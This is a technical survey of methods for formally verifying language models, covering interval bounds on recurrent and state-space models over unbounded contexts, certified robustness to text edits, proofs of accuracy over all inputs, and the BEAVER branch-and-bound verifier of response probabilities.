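Every certificate on GPT-2 applies to a text of fixed length, and longer texts require much more computation. Recurrent models avoid one source of this growth because they keep a fixed-size list of numbers, called the state, and update it once per token. In *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) ask whether interval bounds on this state can still prove something after a text of any length.

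### A state of fixed size

Mamba, a recurrent alternative to the transformer, belongs to a family called state-space models. Each number in its state, called a channel, follows a simple rule:

$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + u_t.$$

The decay factor $a_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of its old value the channel keeps. The injection $u_t$ is the amount the new token adds. A Mamba layer computes both from its last four inputs, and each layer takes the output of the layer below as input.

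An interval verifier stores a lower and an upper limit for each channel and replaces them when a token arrives, so the ten-thousandth token takes no more computation than the first. Earlier verifiers for recurrent networks unrolled the model, treating a text of $T$ tokens as a network with $T$ layers, which required fixing the length in advance.

Bounds that are quick to compute do not help if they widen at every step. An error that grows by 1% per token becomes about 21,000 times larger over 1,000 tokens.

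### The wrapping effect

Xie and Alanwar give an example in which the bounds widen even though the true state shrinks. The state has two numbers, it starts at zero, and each input $x_t$ lies between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$:

$$h_t = 0.6 \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} h_{t-1} + \frac12 \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} x_t.$$

The matrix rotates the state by 45 degrees and multiplies its length by $0.6\sqrt2 \approx 0.85$. The effect of old inputs therefore shrinks, and the length of the state is at most about $4.7\epsilon$, however many tokens the model processes.

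Interval arithmetic encloses the state in an upright square. The update tilts that square onto its corner, and the upright square around a tilted one is $\sqrt2$ times as wide. Each step thus multiplies the width by $0.85 \times 1.41 = 1.2$, although every point inside the square has moved closer to zero. With the new input added, the radius of the box is

$$r_t = 1.2\, r_{t-1} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = 2.5\,\epsilon\,(1.2^t - 1).$$

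After 10 tokens this is $13\epsilon$, and after 100 it is about $2 \times 10^8\,\epsilon$. The extra area consists of corners that no real state reaches, but the next step rotates and encloses those corners too. Ramon Moore described this wrapping effect in 1966.

A disk has no corners, so rotating it doesn't change its shape. Enclosing the same state in a disk gives a radius that levels off at $4.7\epsilon$. The failure comes from combining a box with a rotation, so it need not occur in a recurrent model without rotations.

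### Which updates a box can follow

Xie and Alanwar call a type of enclosure exact in time if enclosing the state at every step gives the same result as enclosing the truly reachable states once, at the end. They find three kinds of behaviour in the recurrent layers now in use.

Boxes stay exact across time steps for Mamba and for minGRU, a simplified recurrent layer whose gates depend only on the input. Because the decay factors are never negative and the update does not mix channels, the highest possible next value comes from the highest possible current value. Some sequence of allowed factors and injections produces that next value.

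This result takes the intervals for $a_t$ and $u_t$ as given, and those intervals can be very loose. The minGRU update is $(1-z)h + zg$, where the token determines the gate $z$ and the new content $g$. If $h$ and $g$ are both 1, the update equals 1 for every $z$, but bounding the two products separately for $z$ in $[0.1, 0.3]$ gives $[0.8, 1.2]$.

To measure the total looseness, Xie and Alanwar compared how far a tiny perturbation lowers the certified margin with how far it can lower the true margin. In ordinarily trained models, the ratio ranged from about 500 to 178,000. It changed little with context length, shifting by a factor of 0.69 to 1.06 when the context grew from 256 to 4,096 tokens. No theorem guarantees this stability for models with more than one layer, where the looseness can in principle grow with distance.

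Other state-space models use complex decay factors, which rotate the state as well as shrink it. A factor of magnitude $\rho$ and angle $\theta$ multiplies the width of a square box by $\rho(|\cos\theta| + |\sin\theta|)$, which can exceed 1 even when $\rho$ does not. On two trained models of this kind, the box bounds were too loose by a factor of about $10^{65}$ with no extra context. With 1,024 or more tokens of context, the bounds overflowed double-precision arithmetic on almost every document.

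On the same networks, the looseness of disks stayed near 5,000 or 6,000 at every length, and disks certified 89% and 93.5% of documents after an endless context, for embedding changes of at most $10^{-8}$. Xie and Alanwar prove that a disk's radius is never more than $\pi/2$ times what it needs to be, however many steps the model takes. The proof requires a rotation that does not depend on the input. If the token sets the angle of rotation, no constant limit holds, and it is unknown whether another shape would do better.

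In LSTMs and GRUs, two older recurrent designs, the gates depend on the previous state, so every channel can affect every other. Their states stay between $-1$ and 1, so a box cannot diverge, but it can fill much of that range. Xie and Alanwar construct a small LSTM in which the true spread of the state is proportional to $\epsilon$, while the box always ends up at least 0.94 wide. At $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, the box reaches half that width after 90 steps.

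Trained gated networks behave similarly. On typical documents their true dynamics contracted slightly, while the interval version grew by a factor of 1.2 to 2.3 per token. With a single uncertain token, the boxes certified nothing once that token was 128 or more tokens from the end. On Mamba, by contrast, the certified radius grew with distance, because a distant word matters less. Full CROWN still gave useful radii on gated networks at a distance of 64 tokens, but one bound took nearly three minutes. Zonotopes also reached further with more noise variables. Nobody has yet found a fixed-size enclosure that works for gated cells over unlimited time.

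### An interval the state cannot leave

For nonnegative decay factors, a short calculation replaces the endless sequence of updates. Let $a$ lie in an interval with centre $a_c$, radius $a_r$ and upper end $a_{hi} < 1$, and let $u$ have centre $u_c$ and radius $u_r$. If the state $h$ lies within $r$ of $c$, the next state differs from $a_c c + u_c$ by

$$(a - a_c)\,c + a\,(h - c) + (u - u_c).$$

That expression is therefore the new centre $c'$. Bounding the three terms one by one gives the new radius:

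$$r' = u_r + a_r |c| + a_{hi}\, r.$$

The rules for the centre and the radius both contract, so repeating them leads to a fixed point:

$$c^* = \frac{u_c}{1 - a_c}, \qquad r^* = \frac{a_r |c^*| + u_r}{1 - a_{hi}}.$$

Once the state is between $c^* - r^*$ and $c^* + r^*$, no allowed input can move it out. For example, with $a = 0.5$ and $u$ in $[0.9, 1.1]$, the interval is $[1.8, 2.2]$. The lowest possible next value is $0.5 \times 1.8 + 0.9 = 1.8$, and the highest is $0.5 \times 2.2 + 1.1 = 2.2$.

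The same argument covers a repeated passage of $P$ tokens. One pass through the passage multiplies the old centre by the product of the $P$ central decay factors, adds a constant, and changes the radius in a similar way. This combined map also has a fixed point, which gives one interval for each position in the passage. Those intervals become the inputs to the next layer. Each copy of the passage can contain different perturbations because the intervals already allow for all of them.

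The fixed point describes the state only after an endless context. Suppose the model reads a one-token document after the context, with the same $a$ and $u$, and gives the right label if the final state exceeds 1.45. After an endless context, the state is at least 1.8, so the proof succeeds. But a real model's state starts at zero. With one context token and the lowest injections, the state is 0.9 after the context and $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.35$ after the document, so the label is wrong.

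To cover every number of copies, Xie and Alanwar enclose the whole path from zero to the fixed point. After $k$ copies the centre is $(1 - \pi^k)\,c^*$, where $\pi$ is the product of the central decay factors over one copy, so it always lies between 0 and $c^*$. The radius also has a bound that holds for every $k$. In the example, the state before the document lies in $[0, 2.2]$ for any number of copies, including none, and after the document it lies in $[0.9, 2.2]$. This proves a label that requires more than 0.875 for every context length. The method correctly fails to prove the threshold of 1.45.

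This interval has to contain the unperturbed states for every number of copies, so it does not shrink to a point as the perturbations shrink to zero. On ordinarily trained models with embedding changes of at most $10^{-8}$, the version for every number of copies therefore certified at most 0.5% of documents, while the endless-context version certified between 84% and 93.5%.

### Training models that keep their certificates

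The trained models are small, with two layers of width 64, and label film reviews of up to 512 words as positive or negative. The specification lets each word change to any of up to eight near-synonyms, in any combination. It also puts a passage of licence text, whose words can change too, in front of the review.

Ordinary training gave no certificates under this specification. Mamba classified 87.9% of reviews correctly, and a search for harmful synonyms lowered that to about 50%. Its accuracy against the worst choice of synonyms is therefore between 0 and about 50%.

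Adding interval bounds to the training objective, as Gowal and colleagues did for images, produced some certificates. The table gives averages over three runs. S4D is a state-space layer whose decay factors do not depend on the input. The version used here has real factors rather than complex ones.

| Model | Correct without changes | Certified, review alone | Certified, endless context | Certified, any number of copies |
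|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 61.7% | 47.6% | 3.8% | 2.8% |
| minGRU | 67.6% | 52.3% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| S4D | 64.2% | 42.5% | 39.8% | 33.2% |

These accuracies are poor for a task with two labels. One Mamba run and one S4D run gave nearly the same answer to every review. The LSTM and GRU gave every review the same label, so they were right on 47.4% of reviews and "certified" on the same 47.4% after thousands of tokens of context. Xie and Alanwar stopped this line of training, as their own rules required, after four of their five preregistered criteria failed.

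They traced most of the lost Mamba and minGRU certificates to very slow channels, where $a$ is close to 1. In these two models, the injection shrinks in proportion to $1 - a$. If the injection has radius $(1-a)\,g$, the radius after $K$ tokens is $g\,(1 - a^K)$, which approaches $g$ as $K$ grows. With $a = 0.99999$, it is only about $0.005\,g$ after 512 tokens. Training on 512-word reviews can therefore reduce the penalty by slowing a channel down, without making the model more robust to long contexts. The S4D injection has no factor of $1 - a$, and S4D kept most of its certificates.

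As a test, Xie and Alanwar recomputed the bounds with each slow channel limited to the uncertainty it accumulates over 1,024 tokens. Across the six Mamba and minGRU runs, this restored 66% to 100% of the certificates that had failed because the bounds were too wide.

A second study included the bound for every number of copies in the training objective from the start, used a gentler schedule, and capped each channel's memory at about 512 tokens. The minGRU models classified 83.7% of reviews correctly and had certificates for any number of copies on 72.2%, 2.8 percentage points fewer than for the review alone. Mamba kept 99% of its certificates, but its accuracy fell by 9.9 points on average, and two of the three runs ended below the 78% minimum the researchers had set.

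A model that forgets its context is easier to certify against that context. When the capped models read a review followed by 4,096 neutral words, they retained no detectable trace of the review. On a separate task that required memory, only a much longer cap of 2,048 tokens preserved both the certificates and most of the memory.

Even the successful certificates cover narrow sets of contexts. A proof for one repeated passage doesn't apply to a different passage, and the specification allows no insertions or deletions. Xie and Alanwar also tried to cover every possible sequence over a set of tokens by enclosing the tokens' embeddings in one box. With a single token, repeated any number of times, this certified 85.5% of reviews for the capped Mamba and 75.7% for the capped minGRU. With eight tokens it certified none, because most points in the box are not the embedding of any token.

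The proofs apply to ideal networks that compute with exact real numbers. Xie and Alanwar rechecked 208,020 certificates from the second study with rounding errors included in the bounds, and all remained valid, but this check also covers only the ideal network. In an earlier Mamba model that reads text byte by byte, 11% of the first layer's decay factors rounded to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. A channel with a decay factor of 1 retains its past state without decay, so the deployed network does not contract as the proof assumes. The memory cap prevents such rounding in the later models.

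### When the output becomes the next input

Each of these models reads a context and a review that do not depend on its output, then returns one label rather than generating text. A text generator uses its current state to determine each token, and that token then changes the state used for the next one.

The easy case is greedy decoding with a proof at every step, as in the chaining argument, because the next input is then a known token. Once the first layer's four-input window contains only known tokens, its $a_t$ and $u_t$ are exact numbers, and the rule for the radius reduces to $r' = a\,r$. Uncertainty about the prompt fades as the response grows. The verifier can also continue from its current state box, whereas a transformer's verifier still has to account for the uncertain prompt at every step.

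If a proof fails at one step, feedback can undo the contraction. Take $h_t = 0.5\,h_{t-1} + u_t$, and let $u_t$ be the model's output, which is $1$ when $h_{t-1}$ is at least zero and $-1$ otherwise. For any fixed sequence of inputs, each step halves the distance between two states. With feedback, states that start at $0.01$ and $-0.01$ approach $2$ and $-2$ respectively. The interval $[-2, 2]$ is a correct invariant for any $u_t$ in $[-1, 1]$, but it no longer distinguishes the two responses. Analysing the two outputs separately works here because a state that is at least zero is positive from then on, and a negative state stays negative.

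A certificate that allows any token at every step doesn't depend on how the model chooses tokens, but this certificate over a token set already failed with eight tokens, and a language model has tens of thousands. Xie and Alanwar also prove a limit that applies when text follows the information a prediction needs, as a response follows its prompt. In their nonnegative models, the influence of early text eventually fades, so two documents with different labels get almost the same scores once enough identical text follows. No single enclosure covering every length of later text can therefore certify both labels. Separate bounds for each length, or one bound for all lengths up to a maximum, remain possible.

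Control engineers have studied feedback of this kind for longer. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) distinguishes open-loop verification, which relates a network's inputs to its outputs, from closed-loop verification, which also includes the physical system the network steers. In one example, an aircraft taxis by itself. The controller's output moves the aircraft, and its new position becomes part of the next input.

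*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's 2026 competition, in which four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) worked on 12 benchmarks. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains that the specification for such systems concerns the states of the physical model, not just the network's output. For a text generator, the corresponding specification is an oracle's test on the finished response.

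Errors behave differently in the two loops. A controller usually returns a continuous quantity such as a steering angle, so a small error in the state causes a small error in the command, and the verifier must track both through later steps. The token a generator feeds back is either the right one or a different one. The generator's loop is simpler in one respect, because appending a token is an exact rule, while a model of an aircraft is only an approximation.

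Closed-loop verifiers often unroll the loop for a fixed time, which for text means a cap on response length. To prove a property over unlimited time, they can divide the possible states into a finite number of cells, work out which cells can lead to which, and search the resulting graph. This suits a system with a few physical variables. The small Mamba in these experiments has 4,096 numbers in its state, so splitting each number's range in two would produce $2^{4096}$ cells.

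## Proofs that cover every string in a set

On the small recurrent models, enclosing the embeddings of eight tokens in one box was enough to lose every certificate. Text changes by whole tokens or characters, and a box around embeddings describes such changes badly. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) gives the example of replacing one character anywhere in a text. Since any position could change, the box has to include the whole alphabet at every position. It then contains every text of that length, and no useful classifier gives all of those the same label. A box also has a fixed number of positions, so it cannot describe an insertion or a deletion.

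The alternative is to start from the set of strings and use the network's weights instead of running it on each one. Researchers have done this for sets that range from the single-typo variants of a text to every input a model can receive, but almost always for one-layer networks.

### A few edits to a sentence

Abad Rocamora and colleagues count edits by Levenshtein distance, the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. In AG News, a collection of news items sorted by topic, a text can have up to 85,686 neighbours at distance 1 and billions at distance 2.

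Their method, LipsLev, computes a number $G$ from the weights such that one edit can never change the margin between two classes by more than $G$. If the margin is 2.5 times $G$, no two edits can change the label. For a network with one convolutional layer,

$$G = \lVert w_y - w_{y'} \rVert \cdot M(K) \cdot M(E).$$

Here $M(E)$ is the most one edit can change the embeddings, $M(K)$ is the most the convolution can amplify that change, and $w_y$ and $w_{y'}$ are the output weights of the two classes.

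Convolutions suit this argument because each output depends on a short window of characters. An inserted character shifts everything after it, but the later windows still contain the same characters. The network adds up the outputs of all windows, so the shift makes no difference, and only the few windows that touch the edit affect the result.

On AG News, one such network labelled 74.8% of texts correctly. Running it on every neighbour showed that 62.1% kept the correct label after any single edit, and this took about 29 seconds per text. LipsLev certified 38.8% for one edit in about a hundredth of a second. For two edits it certified 13.9%, while 46.5% were still labelled correctly under an attack. Interval bounds certified only 29.1% for one edit and took longer than trying every neighbour.

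LipsLev does not cover transformers. Their tokenizers merge characters, so one typo can change several tokens, and standard attention has no finite constant like $G$ that holds for all inputs.

Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2024), in *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN*, introduced ARC-Tran, a tool that certifies one small kind of transformer against edits to its input text. The tool takes a list of edit rules, each with a limit on how often it may apply. One rule might delete "to" or "the" at most once, and another might replace "movie" with "film" at most once. To certify an input, ARC-Tran must prove that the model gives the same label to every text the rules can produce from it.

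An earlier tool by the same researchers, ARC, did this for LSTMs. It reads the original and the edited text in parallel and keeps one box of possible states for each combination of position in the original, position in the edited text, and edits used so far. All edited texts that match on all three share a box, so the number of boxes grows with the length of the text and the number of allowed edits, but much more slowly than the number of edited texts.

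ARC relies on the fact that an LSTM's next state depends only on its current state and the next token. Attention depends on all earlier tokens, so the obvious extension is to store boxes for all earlier keys and values, but these boxes don't record which edits occur together. For example, if the text is "A B", "a" and "b" are synonyms of the two words, and the rules allow one substitution, then the allowed texts include "a B" and "A b". Separate boxes for the two words also admit "a b", which uses two substitutions.

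ARC-Tran avoids this by computing attention as a running average. Let $s_i = q_n \cdot k_i$ be the score between the last token's query and the $i$-th key, and let $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. Starting from $g_1 = s_1$ and $f_1 = v_1$, the updates are

$$g_i = \log\left(e^{g_{i-1}} + e^{s_i}\right), \qquad f_i = \sigma(s_i - g_{i-1})\,v_i + \sigma(g_{i-1} - s_i)\,f_{i-1}.$$

$g_i$ is the logarithm of the softmax denominator so far, and $f_i$ is the weighted average of the values so far. In the updated average, the new token's value has weight $e^{s_i}/(e^{g_{i-1}} + e^{s_i}) = \sigma(s_i - g_{i-1})$, and the old average has the remaining weight. After the last token, $f_n$ equals the attention output. The pair $(f_i, g_i)$ is a state of fixed size, so ARC's bookkeeping applies again.

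An edit can also change a token's position, which matters because a transformer usually adds a position code to each token's embedding before attention. For example, deleting "to" from "to the" moves "the" to the first place. ARC-Tran therefore keeps the token embedding $t_j$ separate from the position code $p_i$ and uses $e_{i,j} = t_j + p_i$ for the $j$-th original token at the $i$-th place.

The test model was a sentiment classifier with one layer, two attention heads and no layer normalisation. The rules allowed up to two duplicated words and two synonym substitutions. The method also handles deletions, but the experiment did not include any. When the bounds were part of training, the model labelled 79.2% of sentences correctly, and ARC-Tran certified 64.8%. Testing every allowed text showed that the model's label actually stayed correct under all edits for 72.7% of sentences. An ordinarily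 trained model was about as accurate and stayed correct under all edits for 63.3% of sentences, but ARC-Tran certified only 9.1%. Training with the bounds therefore mainly made the model easier to verify.

The construction fails when a second layer is added. With one layer, the classifier uses only the last token's query, so the verifier has to enclose just one query in advance. The second layer reads the first layer's output at every position, and each output is an average computed with a different query. The queries of later tokens are not yet available when the verifier processes the first token, so it cannot start computing the averages that depend on them. It would have to either store all the earlier keys and values, which would again allow impossible texts like "a b", or run a separate recurrence for every position and find a way to keep the edits consistent across them.

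### Text that cannot change the next token

*Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs* (Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron, 2025) considers inputs in which a whole passage can be any text, rather than edits that keep most of a sentence in place. The input consists of a fixed text $s$, a free text $t$ of at most $n_{\text{free}}$ tokens, and a fixed last token $q$. The text $s$ overwhelms the model if greedy decoding picks the same next token for every possible $t$.

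The algorithm tries to prove this in five steps:

1. It bounds the effect of the free text on layer normalisation.
2. For every position, it bounds the attention score that the last token can give it. At a free position, this means taking the highest and lowest score over the whole vocabulary.
3. It turns these scores into a limit on the free text's total share of attention.
4. It carries the resulting uncertainty through the rest of the layer to get $W$, a bound on how far any next-token score can differ between two allowed inputs.
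5. It runs the model on one allowed input and measures the gap between the top two scores. If $W$ is less than half the gap, the model is overwhelmed. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

The last step is the same margin argument as for rounding errors, with $W$ in place of $\eta$. The third step decides whether $W$ is small enough. Suppose all attention scores lie between $-1$ and $1$ and the free text has 10 tokens. With 50 fixed tokens, its share of attention can be at most

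$$\frac{10\,e}{10\,e + 50\,e^{-1}} \approx 0.60,$$

and with 500 fixed tokens at most 0.13. A long enough fixed text leaves the free text little influence, whatever it contains.

Time and memory grow roughly as $n_{\text{fix}}^2 + n_{\text{free}}^3$, where $n_{\text{fix}}$ and $n_{\text{free}}$ are the numbers of fixed and free tokens. For 500 fixed and 26 free tokens, this sum is about 270,000, before constant factors that depend on the model. The BERT vocabulary that the researchers used allows about $10^{117}$ texts of 26 tokens. Each length of free text needs its own run.

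A proof of this form covers all free texts because every step takes the worst case over all tokens at every free position. But the published argument for arbitrary free text has a gap. The paper defines layer normalisation with averages taken across positions, whereas a standard transformer normalises each position separately. The free text can therefore change the normalised vectors of the fixed tokens and move attention from one fixed token to another. The bound accounts only for changes in the fixed tokens' combined share of attention. If two fixed tokens have weights of 0.6 and 0.3 and the weights swap, the combined share is still 0.9, but the output changes. With standard normalisation, this cannot happen in a one-layer model because the fixed tokens' vectors do not depend on the free text.

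The reported proofs cover a smaller set, where this problem doesn't arise. Stambler and colleagues let the free text be any reordering of one passage. Reordering leaves the averages unchanged, so the normalisation is constant and the fixed tokens' weights rise and fall in proportion. A linear program then assigns one token to each position to find the arrangement that receives the most attention. The printed bound for this case omits the value matrix from a term whose derivation includes it, so the proofs are valid only if the code includes the matrix.

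The model had one layer of width 512 and was trained on AG News. The two free passages came from *Hamlet* and *The Old Man and the Sea*. The 26 words and punctuation marks in the *Hamlet* passage can be arranged in more than $10^{24}$ orders. The fixed text was random characters, news sentences or the repeated phrase "what is it", up to 500 tokens in all, and the last token was a question mark. The bound on $W$ barely changed when the fixed text was short, but it dropped sharply at around 180 tokens and again at around 350. In some settings it became small enough for a proof.

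Stambler and colleagues also applied the chaining argument for greedy decoding, letting the model continue writing and repeating the proof at each step. For the *Hamlet* passage after random or repeated text, the proofs kept succeeding, so the generated text was the same for every order of the passage. For the longer passage and for news sentences, the bound grew after a few tokens and the proofs failed.

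This kind of claim is still narrow. It shows that a model ignores part of its input, which a model that answers questions properly should not do, but it does not establish whether the output is acceptable. It may be more useful for proving failures. If the fixed text is a problem and the free text is an instruction placed after it, a proof would show that no instruction of that length can get the model to solve the problem.

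For deeper models, Stambler and colleagues found the bounds too loose to use. A weaker statement does hold at any depth. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) proves that, for any transformer, there is a constant $C$ such that changing the free text after a fixed prefix moves the output by at most

$$C \cdot \frac{\text{length of free text}}{\text{length of prefix}},$$

provided the free text keeps its length and its last token. So the free text's influence fades as the prefix grows. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* derives a related limit from the fact that a fixed model's attention scores are bounded, so that no token among $j$ can receive more than a constant divided by $j$ of the attention. Such constants can be enormous. If scores range from $-10$ to $10$, this one is $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, and the limit excludes nothing until the context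 is longer than that.

### Accuracy over every input

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) covers every input of a fixed length, with no part of the text held fixed. It proves that a model gives the right answer on at least a certain share of these inputs, which requires a task where every input has a known right answer. The models read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. They are transformers with one attention head, width 32, no feed-forward layer and no normalisation.

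Running the models on all $64^4$ inputs, about 16.8 million, is possible and gives their exact accuracy, which averages 99.92% over 151 trained models. The aim was to prove an accuracy nearly as high with far less computation by understanding how the models work.

The researchers took one model apart and found that its attention head attends more to larger numbers, with the attention weight rising about 3.4-fold each time the number increases by one, and then copies whatever it attends to. Each proof consists of a program that computes a number from the model's weights and a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The bound therefore holds even if the researchers' account of the model is wrong, though it would then be low.

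One of these proofs covers mixed inputs by checking simpler ones. If the model is right on 5, 5, 40, 12 and on 9, 9, 40, 12, it is also right on 5, 9, 40, 12. Once the last number has fixed the query, whether a wrong answer wins depends on a sum with one term per number, as in the fixed-query problem for single attention heads. A mixture of 5 and 9 can't give a larger sum than two copies of whichever number favors the wrong answer more. The program also allows for the worst order of the numbers. It then has to check only inputs with at most three different numbers, so the computation grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, however long the input is.

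For a vocabulary of 50,000, even the cube of the vocabulary size is about $10^{14}$, so the researchers also looked for proofs that grow more slowly. These proofs have to bound parts of the model separately, so they can combine worst cases that no single input produces. Suppose one part depends mainly on a number that also affects a second part. Averaging the first part for each value of that number, and moving those averages into the second part before minimising, removes most of this error.

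The table gives averages over the trained models, for inputs of 4 and 20 numbers.

| Proof | Operations, 4 numbers | Proved accuracy | Operations, 20 numbers | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $10^{14}$ | 99.9% | $4 \times 10^{44}$ | not feasible |
| Cubic | $3 \times 10^7$ | 95.3% | $5 \times 10^8$ | 88.4% |
| Sub-cubic | $2 \times 10^6$ | 70.2% | $2 \times 10^7$ | 56.1% |
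| Sub-cubic, without moving averages | $2 \times 10^6$ | 34.9% | $2 \times 10^7$ | 48.6% |
| Cheapest bounds for attention scores and direct path | $2 \times 10^6$ | 28.3% | $2 \times 10^7$ | 32.1% |

The cubic proof for 20 numbers took less than two minutes. There are about $10^{36}$ inputs of that length, and running the model on all of them would take roughly $2^{70}$ times the computation used to train GPT-3. But an accuracy bound is weaker than a claim about every input. This one allows the model to be wrong on up to 11.6% of inputs, or about $10^{35}$, and someone looking for failures can choose among them.

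Set beside the other methods, this result covers by far the largest set of strings.

| Method | What stays true | Strings in the set |
|---|---|---|
| Abad Rocamora and colleagues | same topic label after one edited character | up to 85,686 |
| Zhang and colleagues (ARC-Tran) | same sentiment label after two duplications and two synonyms | about 140,000 for 20 words with two synonyms each |
| Stambler and colleagues | same next token for every order of a passage | more than $10^{24}$ |
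| Gross and colleagues | right answer on at least 88.4% of inputs | about $10^{36}$ |

In the first two rows, enumeration is feasible and gives the exact answer, so a bound is useful mainly for speed or for training. Enumeration is infeasible in the last two. A proof about a one-layer model can treat each token's contribution separately, so the number of strings is evidently not the main obstacle.

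### Noise in the weights

The proofs that need the least computation lose so much accuracy because of small irregularities that nobody can explain. In the models that find the largest number, one pattern accounts for nearly all of the attention scores and is about 620 times as strong as the next. The scores come from multiplying several weight matrices, and a proof can save computation by keeping only the main pattern in each matrix and bounding the rest.

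The leftovers are each small and largely cancel in the real model. Without an explanation for the cancellation, the proof has to assume they combine in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound is orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which makes the accuracy bound vacuous. Multiplying the matrices out would show the true error, but the proof was meant to avoid that computation. The same gap between typical and worst-case error made sampled bounds unreliable on GPT-2. Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation for why such errors stay small.

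Models with a more dominant main pattern tended to get better bounds from proofs of the same length. Later work tested whether better explanations also improve the bounds. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) turned competing accounts of how small networks learn algebraic operations into proofs of accuracy, and a more detailed account gave a tighter bound from a proof of the same length. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studied the feed-forward layer that Gross and colleagues had left out of their models, and explained it as a form of numerical integration. Earlier researchers had described that layer only by listing its output for every input, which explains nothing and saves no computation.

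These explanations all took human work for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) sets out a way to automate that work, using a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe the activations of many layers with one shared list of features. If $\varepsilon_{l-1}$ bounds the error of that description at one layer, the error at the next is at most

$$\varepsilon_l = K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \tau_l,$$

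where $K_l$ is the most that the layer can stretch a difference and $\tau_l$ is the new error made there. If every layer can stretch differences tenfold, an early error grows 10,000-fold over four layers.

Much of $\tau_l$ comes from features that act on the same neuron at once. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature at a neuron typically made up 30% of the total feature strength there. Training the crosscoder to avoid overlap raised this share to 80% but increased reconstruction error by about a fifth. The bounds are then non-vacuous for a single feed-forward layer, but still vacuous for the full model.

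Gross and colleagues suggest estimating how the noise typically behaves instead of bounding its worst case. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center, does this for wide feed-forward networks with random, untrained weights. It estimates their average loss without running them on sample inputs, using less computation than sampling. Such an estimate can be very accurate, but it is not a sound bound, because the noise in a particular trained model may not behave typically.

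## BEAVER: branch-and-bound over a model's possible responses

BEAVER, a verifier that Wadhwa and colleagues first published in December 2025, applies branch-and-bound to a model's possible responses instead of its neurons. It runs the model on actual pieces of text and reads off the next-token probabilities. Nearly every proof so far encloses some part of the network in a simpler shape and loses precision there. BEAVER never has to bound anything inside the model, so it avoids this loss and works on models with 70 billion parameters, more than 500 times as many as GPT-2 small, but each run covers only one prompt.

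### A tree of partial responses

For a fixed prompt $x_0$ and oracle $\Phi$, BEAVER bounds the probability that a sampled response passes the test:

$$P = \sum_{y:\ \Phi(y) = 1} P(y \mid x_0).$$

The probability of a bad response is $1 - P$.

The search builds a tree whose root is the empty response. Every other node is a partial or finished response $s$, and its probability $\mu(s)$ is the product of the next-token probabilities on the path to it. For a partial response, this is the chance that the model's answer begins with $s$. At each step, BEAVER picks the most probable open leaf. If that leaf is a partial response, one run of the model (a forward pass) gives the probability of every possible next token, and each continuation becomes a new open leaf. If it is a finished response, the oracle accepts or rejects it without a forward pass.

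Let $A$ be the set of accepted leaves, $R$ the rejected ones and $O$ the open ones. The bounds are

$$P_{LB} = \sum_{s \in A} \mu(s), \qquad P_{UB} = 1 - \sum_{s \in R} \mu(s), \qquad P_{UB} - P_{LB} = \sum_{s \in O} \mu(s).$$

Suppose a response begins with the token a, b or c, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The model stops after a with probability 0.9 and after b with probability 0.8. The oracle accepts the response "a" and rejects "b".

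| Step | Forward passes so far | $P_{LB}$ | $P_{UB}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model on the empty response | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Run it on a: finished response 0.54, other continuations 0.06 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Oracle accepts the finished response "a" | 2 | 0.54 | 1 |
| Run the model on b: finished response 0.24, other continuations 0.06 | 3 | 0.54 | 1 |
| Oracle rejects the finished response "b" | 3 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

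The gap of 0.22 consists of 0.06 after a, 0.06 after b, and the 0.1 for c. $P$ is 0.54 if every remaining response fails and 0.76 if every one passes. A user who requires $P \ge 0.9$ can tell that this prompt falls short without seeing any response that begins with c.

With some oracles, no continuation can repair a violation, so BEAVER can reject a partial response and all its continuations as soon as a violation appears. In the toy example about listing files, where the oracle forbids "rm" and "chmod", eight forward passes without early rejection give bounds of 0.58 and 0.91. Rejecting both commands as soon as they appear saves three passes and lowers the upper bound to 0.83. The version that Wadhwa and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026 worked only with oracles that allow early rejection, but the current version accepts any decidable test on finished responses.

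### Soundness and search order

The soundness argument needs no facts about neural networks. Every finished response either is a leaf of the tree or begins with exactly one unfinished leaf. If generation is certain to end, the finished responses that begin with an unfinished leaf $s$ have total probability $\mu(s)$. The unfinished leaves therefore hold all the probability that the oracle has not yet checked. $P$ is at least the total probability of the accepted leaves, and at most that total plus the probability of the unfinished leaves.

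Expanding a leaf leaves both bounds unchanged, because its children's probabilities add up to the leaf's probability. Each oracle verdict then raises the lower bound or lowers the upper bound. The interval can only shrink, so a user can stop at any time and still have valid bounds.

This kind of accounting predates BEAVER. *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2022) computed lower bounds on the probability of an event by keeping, at each step, the smallest set of partial sequences that covers a chosen share of the probability. *On the Efficient Marginalization of Probabilistic Sequence Models* (2024) includes a proof that the error of such a bound is at most one minus the share covered.

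Wadhwa and colleagues also prove that no search order needs fewer forward passes than always expanding the most probable leaf. Their theorem covers verifiers that start from the empty response, expand one partial response per pass, and stop once no open leaf has $\mu(s)$ above a given tolerance $\epsilon$. Any such verifier must expand every partial response with $\mu(s) > \epsilon$, and always choosing the most probable leaf expands only those.

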